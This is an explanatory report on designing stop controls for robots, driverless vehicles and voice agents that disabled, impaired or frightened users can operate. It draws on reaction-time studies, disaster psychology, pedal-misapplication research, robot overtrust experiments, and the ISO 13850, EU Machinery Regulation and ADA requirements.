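# Stop controls for robots, driverless vehicles and voice agents that work for panicked, impaired and disabled users

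## What a stop control does and how stopping can fail

A stop control lets a person halt a machine or software agent that acts on its own. It may be a button, a switch, a gesture, a spoken word or a command in an app. Most stop controls on robots, driverless vehicles and voice agents suit a person who is calm and can see, reach, press and speak clearly.

Henry Evans has been mute since a brain stem stroke in 2002 and can move little more than his head, left elbow and left thumb. In September 2016 he shaved his own cheeks and jaw at home with a robot arm, which he steered with a head tracker and one mouse button. Grice and Kemp (2019) report in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* that they trained his wife Jane to use the robot's stop buttons, and that two researchers lived in the house and watched every session.

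### Kinds of stop

In machine-safety standards, an emergency stop is a stop function that a single human action starts and that holds until someone resets it. Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023) gives pressing a button and pulling a cable as examples, and describes the familiar device as a red actuator on a yellow background, often with a mushroom-shaped head. Resetting the button does not restart the machine, which needs a separate command. The driverless refuse truck in *Development of an Autonomous Driving Vehicle for Garbage Collection in Residential Areas* has four emergency stop buttons: one between the front seats, one on each side at the rear of the cabin and one on a remote control. The truck stays in its emergency state until a user releases it.

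A run-stop halts a robot much as an emergency stop does but need not meet the emergency-stop standards. *The Wouse*, a paper by Grice, Lee, Evans and colleagues, lists three ways a robot may respond when someone presses one: it may lose all power, it may brake, or its motors may carry the weight of the arm while letting a person push it aside. A user cannot tell from the button's appearance which response to expect.

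Engineers also sort stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives the definitions from the European standard on the electrical equipment of machines:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once. Pulling the plug on an electric fan has the same effect, and the blades coast to rest in their own time.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under power and cuts the power once it stands still. In the IRC5 industrial robot controller, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a section of its product manual, the robot's own motors do the braking and lose power after about one second.
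- Category 2 brakes the machine and leaves the power on. A robot arm that pauses and holds a cup level is an example.

wenglor's *Stop Category* adds a restriction: a category 2 stop may not serve as the shutdown in the event of danger. An emergency stop therefore belongs to category 0 or 1, and a "pause" button is something else, even if it is the only button a user can reach.

### Why cutting power is not always safe

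The choice of stop category depends on what the machine does when it loses power. Control Design says a gradual category 1 stop is better for an unstable load that could topple. An abrupt stop can also harm a person the machine is holding or touching. The review *Effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy on ankle rehabilitation* warns that a sudden stop may injure the foot.

Some robots have two stops for this reason. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remote-controlled robot with a software stop that leaves its arms powered and holding their position, so that the support crew can move them by hand. A separate hardware stop cuts the battery power, which shuts down the motors, the sensors and the control computer. The difference would matter to someone pinned under an arm, because a helper can lift the arm away after the software stop. On the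 operator's side of the same system, cutting the power makes mechanical brakes lock every joint.

Walking robots are the hardest to stop safely. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out that in classical machine safety a machine counts as safe when its power is off, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. Its safe state is balanced standing, which needs working motors, sensors and software. Even a powered stop can fail if it is too abrupt, because the jolt may be more than the balance controller can absorb. A robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish the step before stopping.

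*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a robot's fallback program will bring it from any given state to a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall or a forbidden collision. If the chance drops below a chosen threshold, the robot starts the stop by itself, before it gets into a position from which it can no longer stop safely. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds that during a fast run or a jump, forcing the robot to stop upright can be worse than a controlled fall. Its stop method succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starts. That is a good result, but a person beside a humanoid cannot assume that pressing the button makes the robot harmless at once.

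### The steps between danger and standstill

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) divides the human part of a stop into perceiving, deciding and moving. Perceiving typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and less when the stimulus is stronger. Three steps may be enough for a technician who knows where the button is and has a free hand. For other users it helps to split the process further, and to include what the machine does:

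1. The person notices the danger. A deaf user does not hear the warning tone of a robot coming from behind.
2. The person decides to act. Someone with a cognitive impairment may not know whether the movement is a fault, or may wait for a carer's permission.
3. The person finds the control. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* shows the button on the rear of the robot, where a blind person standing in front of it has little to go by.
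4. The person reaches it. A wheelchair user may find the button behind a table or above shoulder height.
5. The person operates it. A distressed user may hit the casing beside the button, or shout a word that is not the command.
6. The machine registers the command. A speech recogniser may reject the word "stop" from someone whose speech is slurred.
7. The machine comes to rest. A user with a motor impairment may be unable to pull away while it does.
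8. The person learns that it has stopped. A blind user who gets no sound or vibration may press again, and on an app button that toggles between stop and go, the second press sets the robot moving.

The first six steps must all work before the machine begins to stop. If each succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about 74% of the time. If one step is impossible for a particular user, the sequence always fails for that user, so even a very reliable button is useless to someone who cannot reach it.

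The task itself can also make a stop control unusable when the robot is closest to the user, even if the control works in a demonstration. Grice, Lee and colleagues describe how a robot arm working in front of the user's face may hide the screen or block the head tracker's view, and how the task may require the user to keep still. During feeding, a person who can normally speak may be unable to because their mouth is full.

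### How far the machine travels

These steps take time, and the machine keeps moving during most of them. The basic sum is:

distance travelled = speed × activation time + stopping distance

Activation time runs from when the danger begins until the machine registers the stop command, so it includes the first six steps. Stopping distance is how far the machine travels after that. The sum assumes a steady speed until the command registers; a machine that is speeding up will travel further.

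In the 1980s the American National Standards Institute recommended a slow speed of 25 cm per second for robots with people working near them. If activating the stop takes one second, an arm at that speed travels 25 cm before it starts to brake. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, assumed that people would keep their eyes at least 20 to 30 cm from the robot, and concluded that 17 cm per second left a better margin. But if a user needs five seconds to bring a switch under the chin, even the slower arm would travel 85 cm.

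A designer can turn the sum round to find the highest safe speed:

highest speed = (gap to the person − stopping distance) ÷ activation time

If a robot is 20 cm from a person and needs 5 cm to stop, it can move at up to 15 cm per second when the user takes one second to activate the stop, and at up to 3 cm per second when the user takes five. When the robot is already touching the person, as in shaving, a stop control can only limit how long a bad contact lasts. Grice and Kemp also relied on foam padding, arms that yield when pushed, and slow movements for protection.

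The activation time has to be measured with the people who will use the machine, but early experiments tested a narrow group. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* measured how far a robot arm overran before a person pressed the button, and how often people failed to respond. Its nine subjects were all between 20 and 30 years old.

Stopping distance is easier to find because manufacturers publish it. In Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, it varies with speed, load and how far the arm is extended. Rainbow Robotics advises users to allow up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes. Under constant braking, the distance grows with the square of the speed. A faster machine may also be more frightening. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a virtual-reality experiment with 56 people,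 ratings of surprise and fear rose with the speed of the arm.

Many published response times leave out the time a person takes to act. Ding and colleagues calculate a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds for their humanoid, of which the mechanical stop takes up to 1.0 second. Their calculation assumes that a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, gives the stop command. If a person had to press a button instead, the total would also include the time to notice the danger, decide to stop the robot, and find, reach and press the button.

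A driverless vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels about 8 m farther for each second of delay in stopping. A voice agent can speak more words or place more orders during the delay.

### Permanent, temporary and situational impairment

An impairment can be permanent, such as blindness or paralysis, or temporary, such as a broken arm that prevents someone from using a two-handed control for some weeks. It can also be situational, meaning that it comes from the surroundings or the task. Thick gloves dull the sense of touch, and smoke hides a red button from someone with perfect eyesight. Alcohol does not fit neatly into one group, but while its effects last it can slow decisions, slur speech and make a hand miss its target.

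For design, how long an impairment lasts matters less than which step of stopping it blocks. A button that a blind person can find by touch also serves a sighted person in smoke. The overlap is limited, because someone with a broken arm can usually still use the other arm and speak, and Evans could do neither. Impairments also add up. A robot arm that blocks the head tracker, for example, removes one of the few input channels its user has. Trials with gloved or blindfolded volunteers can expose some faults in a control, but they cannot replace trials with disabled users.

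### Missed and false activations

A missed activation occurs when a person needs to stop the machine and tries to, but the machine registers no stop command. If the person never tries because they don't notice the danger, the injury may be just as bad, but this is not a missed activation and anyone testing a control should count it separately. A false activation occurs when the machine registers a stop command that nobody intended or that no emergency called for.

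Reducing missed stops tends to increase accidental stops, and vice versa, because real attempts and accidental signals overlap. Any control has a threshold, such as the force needed to press a button, the loudness and clarity of a spoken word, or the size of a muscle movement. A frail user's weak press may be lighter than an accidental knock from an elbow. Raising the threshold means fewer knocks stop the machine but more weak presses fail, and lowering it does the opposite.

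*The Wouse* describes a prototype that stops a robot when the user winces. In a small trial, it produced no false activations while four people scraped tape off their faces against a robot-held tool, but it recognised only two of their four deliberate winces. Grice, Lee and colleagues note that they could make it more sensitive, but this would cause more false stops.

In *WAFFLE* (2025), a study of robot-assisted feeding, the problem was instead that the robot stopped when people opened their mouths in anticipation of the food. For later sessions, the researchers made the robot finish its movement once it was within 5 cm of the mouth. This prevents false stops within that distance, but the same signal can no longer stop the robot there, so the user needs another way to stop it.

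A designer can lower both error rates at once only by separating the signals better, through a better sensor, a closer fit to the individual or more evidence before acting. Gathering more evidence takes time. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads robot commands from the muscle signals of a man with paralysed hands. The software acts only when at least 6 of 11 successive readings agree, which takes 240 to 440 milliseconds. If a stop command went through the same filter, an arm moving at 25 cm per second would travel another 6 to 11 cm before the software acted.

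A missed activation during feeding could end in choking, whereas a false one usually causes a delay, some frustration or a dropped spoon. This difference seems to favor a sensitive control, but ordinary use is so much more common than emergencies that even a small rate of false activation can mean several stops a day, and people may then switch the control off. Grice, Lee and colleagues suggest a "soft-stop" that makes the robot safe without fully removing its power. If false activations are less disruptive, the designer can set a lower threshold.

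### When someone else holds the control

The person at risk is often not the person holding the stop control. In one of Grice and Kemp's studies, 15 people with severe motor impairments operated a robot in Atlanta from elsewhere in the United States. The robot posed no danger to them, but a researcher was in the room with it. At the Evanses' home, Henry was the person at risk, and the stop buttons were meant for other people to press.

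When the person at risk doesn't hold the stop control, the holder has to notice the danger, perhaps from across the room, and may not see pain in the person's face if the robot arm is hiding it. If the person at risk has to signal to the holder, activation time includes both the signal and the holder's response. A mute user may have no quick way to signal.

A second control for the person at risk shortens the path to a stop. The feeding robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) has a run-stop that a user or caregiver can press. Its on-screen stop button fills the whole browser window while the robot moves, so a click anywhere stops it. An experimenter still stood by with a stop button during the study. Georgia Tech's *‘Robots for Humanity’ Helps Man with Quadriplegia Perform Daily Tasks* (2011) had also reported that researchers ready to intervene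 had to be present each time Evans used the robot. In 2016 he had it hold a hairbrush and a towel within reach of his head for about two and a half hours, and was pleased that he needed no caregiver in that time, though researchers were still watching.

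## What stress does to the person who must act

A person who needs to stop a machine in an emergency may be frightened, startled and short of time. Most research on people in that state is about fires, earthquakes, aircraft accidents and car crashes, and little of it covers disabled people. It can still help designers see which steps between the start of the danger and the machine stopping are likely to fail.

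### What "panic" means in disaster research

Disaster researchers have used the word "panic" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it can mean anything from a pounding heart to a stampede. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* describes an early view that people in a crowd act impulsively and selfishly, and that this behaviour spreads from person to person. On this view, mass panic breaks out when danger is close and there are few ways to escape, and it causes many avoidable deaths in evacuations.

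Survivors' own accounts are more mixed. For *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster* (2020), Massazza, Brewin and Joffe interviewed 104 survivors of the 2016 and 2017 earthquakes in central Italy. They asked what each person had felt, thought and done at their most distressing moments, without suggesting any reactions. Fear was reported by 70%, but panic by only 17%. While 72% described actions with a clear goal, 46% had not known what to do and 37% reported physical immobility. The average survivor described 21 reactions, so the same person may well have frozen at one moment and acted sensibly at another.

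These figures don't measure how likely someone is to freeze when a robot arm malfunctions. The researchers interviewed survivors 15 to 20 months after the earthquakes, and the distressing moments included finding bodies as well as the shaking itself. The researchers counted panic only if the survivor used the word.

Disorderly flight does happen. Flight Safety Foundation (1990) contrasts an orderly aircraft evacuation after a bomb scare with the 1985 fire at Manchester, where passengers blocked the aisles and exits and more than 50 people died. It suggests that the passengers' motivation explains much of the difference. People competing for a narrow exit with a fire behind them may be acting rationally. Someone alone at home with a feeding robot has no crowd to compete with, and is more likely to do too little than to flee wildly.

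### Delay, habit and freezing

SHP's *Far from the madding crowd* argues that people in emergencies are more likely to under-react than over-react. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) notes that people often stay in a building when the fire alarm sounds, and sometimes pass a nearby emergency exit to leave by the entrance they know. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) recounts that after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. Wagner gives this as an example of how long it takes to empty a tower, so some of them may have been waiting their turn. During the 2001 attack, announcements told evacuees to go back to their desks.

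Better information can shorten the delay. SHP describes an experiment in the Newcastle Metro in which passengers got out most efficiently when a public-address announcement told them that there was a fire and where it was. If a robot only beeps, its user has to work out what the beep means.

People evacuating a building tend to head for the exit they know, and users probably favor familiar stop controls in the same way. Someone who ends every session by tapping "finish" on a tablet may reach for the tablet in an emergency instead of a red button they have never pressed.

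Freezing is a more extreme kind of delay. Leach (2004), in *Why people freeze in an emergency*, analysed witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiry reports from shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies, and found that witnesses often described people freezing. Freezing delays escape, which increases the danger, which leads to further delay. Leach argues that the mind needs time to take in a new situation and form a response, and a disaster may unfold faster than that. Leach (2005), in *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency*, proposes that time pressure inhibits the supervisory attentional system, the part of the mind that takes over from habit when a situation is new. This would explain why survival training works, since a person who has practised a response does not have to invent it.

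Witness reports can establish that people freeze, but they are a poor guide to how often. Witnesses may remember a motionless passenger better than one who walked out, and people who died cannot be interviewed about what they were thinking. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* cites evidence that about 15% of people freeze, and points out that this is a much weaker claim than the old idea that survivors in general are helpless. The Italian figure of 37% may be higher because it covers any immobility at any of several moments.

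If 15% of users froze when a robot went wrong, even a perfect button would not stop the machine in time for them. A shorter freeze would still delay the stop. A bigger button does not help a user who cannot act, so the machine also needs a way to stop on its own.

### Attention, memory and movement

Stress also affects people who do act. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal narrows attention to the central parts of an event rather than what surrounds them. According to *Myths of trauma memory*, the hypothesis has considerable support, but researchers disagree about the cause. Arousal may narrow attention, as Easterbrook is usually taken to have said, or a horrifying sight may both draw attention and cause the emotion. Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, note that Easterbrook wrote of a drive to withdraw,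 and discuss a newer picture-based experiment that seems to challenge the usual reading.

Laboratory stress is often mild. In *Cognitive tunneling* (1983), it came from being judged by an audience. High-school volunteers did a visual reaction task either alone or in front of that audience. The main task was at the edge of their field of view, to test whether "tunnel vision" is a narrowing of attention rather than of eyesight. If it is, a stressed user may fail to notice a stop button that is well within their field of view.

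Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that few participants in a mock building fire noticed the exit sign, because they were focused on the robot guiding them. A user watching a robot arm come too close may likewise miss a button on the wall. This favors putting the control close to where the user is already looking, whether fear or the arm itself is holding their attention.

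Memory for instructions suffers as well. John Leach and Louise Ansell tested 14 Royal Air Force crew members during a two-week survival exercise that simulated an aircraft coming down, and found that stress impaired the crew's control of attention (Jarrett, 2008, *Why so many people perish needlessly in emergencies*). Leach and Ansell link this to air passengers inflating their life-jackets too early. *The Psychologist* reports a worse case, in which people suffocated in gas masks because they had not opened the filters.

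In both cases people had the right equipment and had begun to use it, but left out a step or took one too soon. A user who must unlock a phone, open an app and confirm a choice to give a stop command has several chances to make the same kind of mistake. The sample of fourteen trained, healthy adults is small, and it can't show how much worse the problem is for someone who already has trouble remembering a sequence.

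Startle is the body's brief, automatic reaction to something sudden. Flight Safety Foundation warns that if a pilot also judges the event to be a threat, an acute stress reaction may follow. Anxious thoughts then crowd out useful ones, working memory suffers, and some people freeze. The Foundation recommends exposing pilots to unexpected events in training to build their confidence in handling them. Pilots have the controls in front of them and years of practice, whereas the user of a home robot may have had only one demonstration and may have to stop the robot just after a loud alarm has startled them. In some people with cerebral palsy, a sudden noise can also set off involuntary arm movements.

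The evidence that stress impairs fine motor control is weaker than people often suggest. Of the Italian survivors, 7% recalled shaking. Being watched may be enough to impair fast, precise mouse movements, even when a person's eye movements stay normal. This is a reason to avoid small on-screen targets, especially for someone who uses a head tracker and has little precision to spare. It does not show that every large movement is unaffected by stress, and a person who can hit a big button hard may still hit the wrong one.

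### Pressing the wrong pedal harder

Car crashes caused by pedal misapplication, in which a driver presses the wrong pedal, are the clearest example of someone repeating an action that makes things worse. Typically, a driver who is parking tries to brake but presses the accelerator. As the car speeds up, the driver still believes that the pedal is the brake and that it isn't working hard enough, so the obvious response is to press harder.

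*Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior Using Event Data Recorders* (2022) bases a detection method on how hard drivers press the pedal. Drivers brake hard in an emergency, so those who press the accelerator by mistake should press it harder than in normal driving, and the car's crash recorder should show it. Automotive Fleet describes cars that accelerate, often at full throttle, with no braking.

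Drivers can remain mistaken about which pedal they pressed even after a crash. *Pedal Misapplication Study* (Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues, 2023), a review for the UK Department for Transport, reports that drivers often insist they pressed the correct one, so investigators have to rely on camera footage and checks of the controls. But sometimes the driver is right. After Toyota drivers reported sudden acceleration, investigators found that some accelerators stuck and that floor mats trapped others, although crash recorders indicated driver error in most cases. A designer should therefore not assume that a user who says "I pressed stop and it kept going" is mistaken.

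Estimates of how often drivers crash after pressing the accelerator instead of the brake vary widely. In *Pedal Application Errors*, Lococo, Staplin and colleagues (2012) estimated about 15 such crashes a month in the United States, but warned that gaps in reporting could make this too low. Ekambaram and colleagues cite a later figure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of 16,000 a year, nearly ninety times as many. Shouse Law Group traces the larger figure to 2,411 crashes in North Carolina between 2004 and 2008, scaled up to the whole country. The North Carolina count included only crashes with a police report in which the driver admitted using the wrong pedal. It would miss drivers who still believed they had pressed the brake, so even 16,000 may be too low.

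Automotive Fleet reports that drivers under 20 and over 65 have pedal-error crashes about four times as often as other age groups. Inexperience and declining ability may both contribute, but the age pattern alone doesn't show how much each does. The Day's *Know your car and stay focused to avoid pedal error* reports that distraction played a part in 44% of pedal-error crashes in North Carolina. Other factors included a leg cast, numbness in the foot and an unfamiliar car.

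Body size may also matter. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reports that women were driving in almost two-thirds of the crashes, although men were involved in 57% of all crashes. NHTSA suggested that shorter drivers fit their cars less well and may be more likely to miss the correct pedal.

Collins, Evans and Hughes (2015), in *Driver Brake and Accelerator Controls and Pedal Misapplication Rates in North Carolina*, looked for a pedal layout that would prevent pedal errors. They chose 32 car models, including ten with high error rates and ten with low rates, and measured three cars of each model. No single dimension correlated strongly with the error rate. A statistical model based on pedal layout alone explained about 48% of the variation in error rates between car models. Adding drivers' average age and height, and the ways these combined with the layout, raised the figure to 94%.

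The close fit deserves some caution because the researchers tried many combinations of variables on only 32 models. A large height difference between the two pedals was associated with more errors among older drivers, but this doesn't show that a small difference is safe for everyone. Collins and colleagues concluded that the best dimensions for one group may not be the best for another.

Professional drivers also press the wrong pedal. Ekambaram and colleagues report 244 pedal-confusion incidents and 75 injuries on London buses between April 2010 and January 2022. Since 2019, new London buses have been required to have a light that shows the driver which pedal is down. Toyota's system intervenes automatically. When it detects an obstacle, it prevents the car from accelerating even if the driver presses the accelerator.

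Pedal errors show that a stop control needs to be hard to confuse with other controls, as well as large and easy to hit. Drivers can mistake the accelerator for the brake because the two pedals sit side by side and need almost the same movement, and a driver who has made the mistake thinks the car is at fault. A robot's remote control with adjacent "stop" and "continue" buttons is prone to the same error, and a single button that toggles between the two is riskier still.

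### Controls that suit an aroused mind

The direct perception-action coupling model is an attempt to base a general approach to design on these effects of stress. It starts from the claim that danger distorts perception, makes words and symbols harder to process and changes how people move. An emergency control should therefore rely on the abilities that remain.

The model combines two ideas from psychology. In direct perception, people see what an object lets them do without reasoning about it. In embodied cognition, thinking depends on the body and its movements. Together they suggest that the look and feel of a control should lead straight to the right movement. The push bar on a fire door works this way, because someone hurrying towards the exit already pushes in the right direction. A screen that asks "Are you sure you want to pause?" fails to do this because the user has to read it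 and choose an answer.

The model's developers applied it to emergency interfaces by argument and example, so most of its support comes from other research. The gas-mask deaths and the early life-jackets fit the model, but they fit the simpler rule that emergency procedures should be short just as well. To test the model, an experimenter would need to compare two stop controls with the same size, position and operating force, one with a printed instruction and one whose shape shows how to use it. If the model is right, stress would slow people more on the control with the printed instruction.

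Drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, an error called pedal misapplication. This happens even though pushing down with a foot is about as direct as an action can be and doesn't require reading a label. Direct controls help only if the wrong control is worked by a different movement.

The model also depends on what the user can perceive and do. A mushroom-shaped button is easy to slap, but that doesn't help Henry Evans, and a blind person needs a shape they can recognise by touch. For Evans, a direct control might use a reaction he already has when a tool hurts him, such as wincing.

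### Reluctance to stop a machine

A user may notice that something is wrong, know where the stop control is and be able to press it, yet still not do so. The best-known evidence is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each participant to a meeting room. It took an efficient route for 13 of the 26 people in the main experiment. For the other 13, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

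While the participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant came out to find the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in. People usually prefer the familiar way out, but all 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes before.

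The researchers then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot, using much smaller groups. In one version, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, but people still followed it in the fire. Only mistakes during the emergency made participants question the robot. Even when it pointed six people towards a dark room with no visible exit, most did not leave safely by the way they had come in.

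Participants may have followed the robot for less alarming reasons than blind trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered: participants may have known they were in no real danger, been polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. Most were college students, and Wagner reports that they gave the emergency low scores for realism. They also had no stop button, so following the robot was not the same as failing to stop it.

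In earlier tests on a computer screen, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. People complied more when the robot and the smoke were physically present, so the result should not be dismissed as an effect of the laboratory. A designer who tests only on screen may overestimate users' willingness to stop a robot.

Suspicion doesn't reliably lead to action. Wagner describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it into a locked building. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had thought it might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of them had let it in. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot gave information that contradicted what people remembered. Many participants who suspected a malfunction or outside interference were still likely to follow its recommendations, whether or not the robot was open about how it worked. Someone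 with memory problems has even more reason to doubt their own memory rather than the robot.

People also regain confidence in a robot when it works well after a failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and after each one had them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Fumbling an object or freezing lowered the robot's perceived reliability more than choosing the wrong object or place did. After a failure, successful runs restored it. A user who saw a feeding robot lunge last month may therefore have stopped expecting trouble after a few weeks of uneventful meals. A robot that often halts because of false activations may seem unreliable, because its user sees the halts as freezing.

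Fear of blame may also make people hesitate, but these experiments do not isolate it. A user may worry about breaking an expensive machine, spoiling a meal or calling a tired carer back into the room, especially if a stop takes ten minutes to undo. If a carer holds the control, the carer may wait for the user to complain while the user waits for the carer to act.

### Design rules

None of these studies tested a stop control on a machine that acts by itself. Below, "tested" means researchers tried the measure in another kind of emergency, and "inferred" means the rule follows from how people behaved.

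1. Name the danger in the warning. "The arm is close to your face" is better than a tone, with a visual or vibrating version for deaf users. Tested for spoken announcements in the Newcastle Metro; inferred for robots.
2. Make the stop a single movement, with nothing to unlock, read or remember first. Inferred from the survival exercise and the misuse of life-jackets and gas masks.
3. Put a control where the user's eyes or hand will already be during the task, but not where they must reach past the moving part. Inferred from research on narrowed attention.
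4. Give the stop a different position, shape and movement from any control that starts or speeds up the machine. Inferred from pedal misapplication.
5. Treat short, long, hard and repeated presses all as "stop", and require a separate action to restart. Inferred from pedal misapplication. Car ignition buttons that stop the engine only when the driver holds them down break this rule.
6. Confirm at once that the machine has registered the command, through a sense the user can rely on. Inferred; London's pedal indicator lights apply a similar idea.
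7. Fit the control to the individual and check the fit again when their seating, strength or sensation changes. Inferred from the measurements by Collins and colleagues, who compared existing cars and did not try out new layouts.
8. Have the machine slow down or stop by itself if it detects danger and the user does not respond. Inferred from research on freezing.
9. Have the machine report a fault while it is happening, and tell the user to stop it. Partly tested: participants questioned the evacuation robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency, but the group was very small. A warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough.
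10. Let people use the emergency control for ordinary pauses, provided that it stops the machine gently and restarting is easy. Pressing it then becomes a habit, and nobody has to justify doing so. Inferred from people's preference for familiar exits and from Leach's account of why training works.

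## What safety and accessibility standards require, and where they conflict

Most rules for stop controls come from two separate fields, machine safety and accessibility. Machine-safety standards cover workers who stand at a machine and can press a button. Accessibility standards cover disabled people using buildings, ticket machines, websites and apps, mostly where a second's delay does no harm. Both matter to a disabled person who has to stop a moving robot at once, but in a few places a designer cannot fully comply with both.

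### The emergency stop function and the button

ISO 13850 is the general standard for emergency stops. Its third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), comes from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Besides the single human action and the manual reset that define an emergency stop, it sets these requirements:

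- The stop is available at all times and overrides every other function in every operating mode. It must not interfere with other protection, such as a mechanism for freeing trapped people.
- No start command works on the stopped operations until someone deliberately releases the device.
- The machine stops without creating new hazards and without the person having to do anything more.

Designers must also make sure that nobody has to think about the effects of a stop before using it. A feeding robot whose arm goes limp when it loses power would break this rule, because a user with a spoon near their face would have to think about where the arm might fall. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a robot that takes ten minutes to restart, though the delay may make people just as reluctant to stop it.

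ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that cannot replace guards or other safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot rely on one alone to make a fast, hard robot arm safe.

Under the rules as summarised by Leuze, a sensor manufacturer, an emergency stop button should be between 0.6 and 1.7 m above the surface the person stands on. A protective collar must not make it harder to press, and neither the button nor its background should carry text or a symbol. Control Design says every operator control station should have an emergency stop, and suggests that maintenance staff carry wireless ones. A wearable stop control might also suit a wheelchair user, although the wireless link adds a point of failure.

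The button has its own International Electrotechnical Commission standard, IEC 60947-5-5, which covers electrical emergency stop devices with a mechanical latch. Leuze notes that these devices must have "positive opening", meaning the button's movement forces the electrical contacts apart instead of relying on a spring. The latch then keeps them apart.

ISO defines an emergency stop device as a "manually actuated control device", wording it takes from the 2005 edition of the IEC standard. It defines the emergency stop function more broadly, requiring only a single human action. A shout or a wince is a human action, but the microphone or face sensor that detects it is hard to describe as manually actuated. On this reading, the wince detector that Grice, Lee and colleagues built could serve as a run-stop but not as the emergency stop device. Henry Evans's robot would still need a standard button,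 which he could not press.

A standard for a particular type of machine takes precedence over ISO 13850 where the two differ, so a robot designer has to check the robot-specific standards as well.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Products lawfully on the market under the old directive before that date may stay on sale, according to the consolidated text (European Union, 2026).

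The regulation's rules on emergency stops closely match ISO 13850. The control must be clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible, and it must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without adding risks. Some of the rules elsewhere in the regulation are useful for disabled users:

- If a machine has several control positions, using one must normally lock out the others, but stop controls are exempt. A user and a carer can therefore each have a working stop control.
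- If a stop leaves the power on, as when a robot arm pauses and holds its position, the machine has to monitor and maintain the stopped condition.
- A lost wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- If one control performs several actions, the machine must clearly display the action and ask for confirmation where necessary. This is a further reason not to put "stop" on a button that has other uses.

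The section on ergonomics comes closest to requiring an accessible stop control. Designers must allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, and must not demand more force than the operator can exert. They must also adapt the interface to operators' foreseeable characteristics. A company that sells a feeding robot for people with paralysed arms can foresee that its users will not be able to hit a button. Where relevant, a machine designed to work with some autonomy must also respond suitably to people's words, gestures, facial expressions or body movements.

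These duties protect the "operator", meaning a person who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. Someone whose carer sets up and starts the feeding robot may not be an operator. They would still be an "exposed person", anyone wholly or partly in the danger zone, but the ergonomic rules don't mention exposed people. The emergency stop must be "quickly accessible", but the regulation does not specify to whom, so a manufacturer could argue that a button within the carer's reach is enough.

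The rules on warnings leave a similar gap. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give "an appropriate acoustic or light signal". A tone alone seems to satisfy this, although a deaf person will not hear it. Warning devices must also be "easily perceived", so a deaf user could argue that a tone is not enough. A clear requirement for two kinds of signal would be better.

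A manufacturer may want to use machine learning to recognise a stop command from a particular user's voice or movements. Manufacturers need an outside body to check the conformity of safety components that use machine learning and keep changing their own behaviour. A detector that treats a user's wince as a stop command and keeps learning at home could well be one of these components. The extra scrutiny is reasonable because a system that adapts to its user might also learn not to respond to that user's stop commands.

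### Physical controls in accessibility standards

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) standards include rules for "operable parts", such as light switches, alarm pulls and door handles. According to the U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards*, a person must be able to use these parts with one hand, without tight grasping, pinching or twisting the wrist, and with no more than 5 pounds (22.2 newtons) of force.

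Operable parts must normally be between 15 and 48 inches (38 and 122 cm) above the floor. The upper limit drops to 44 inches (112 cm) when a wheelchair user has to reach forward over a counter more than 20 inches deep, and to 46 inches (117 cm) when they have to reach sideways over an obstruction more than 10 inches deep. The guide also gives optional ranges for children, such as 20 to 36 inches (51 to 91 cm) for ages three and four.

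The Access Board recommends testing controls with a closed fist, though the standards don't require this. A mushroom-shaped button should pass easily. The Board also notes that raised or flush buttons are easier to use than recessed ones, which is a point against deep guards around a stop button.

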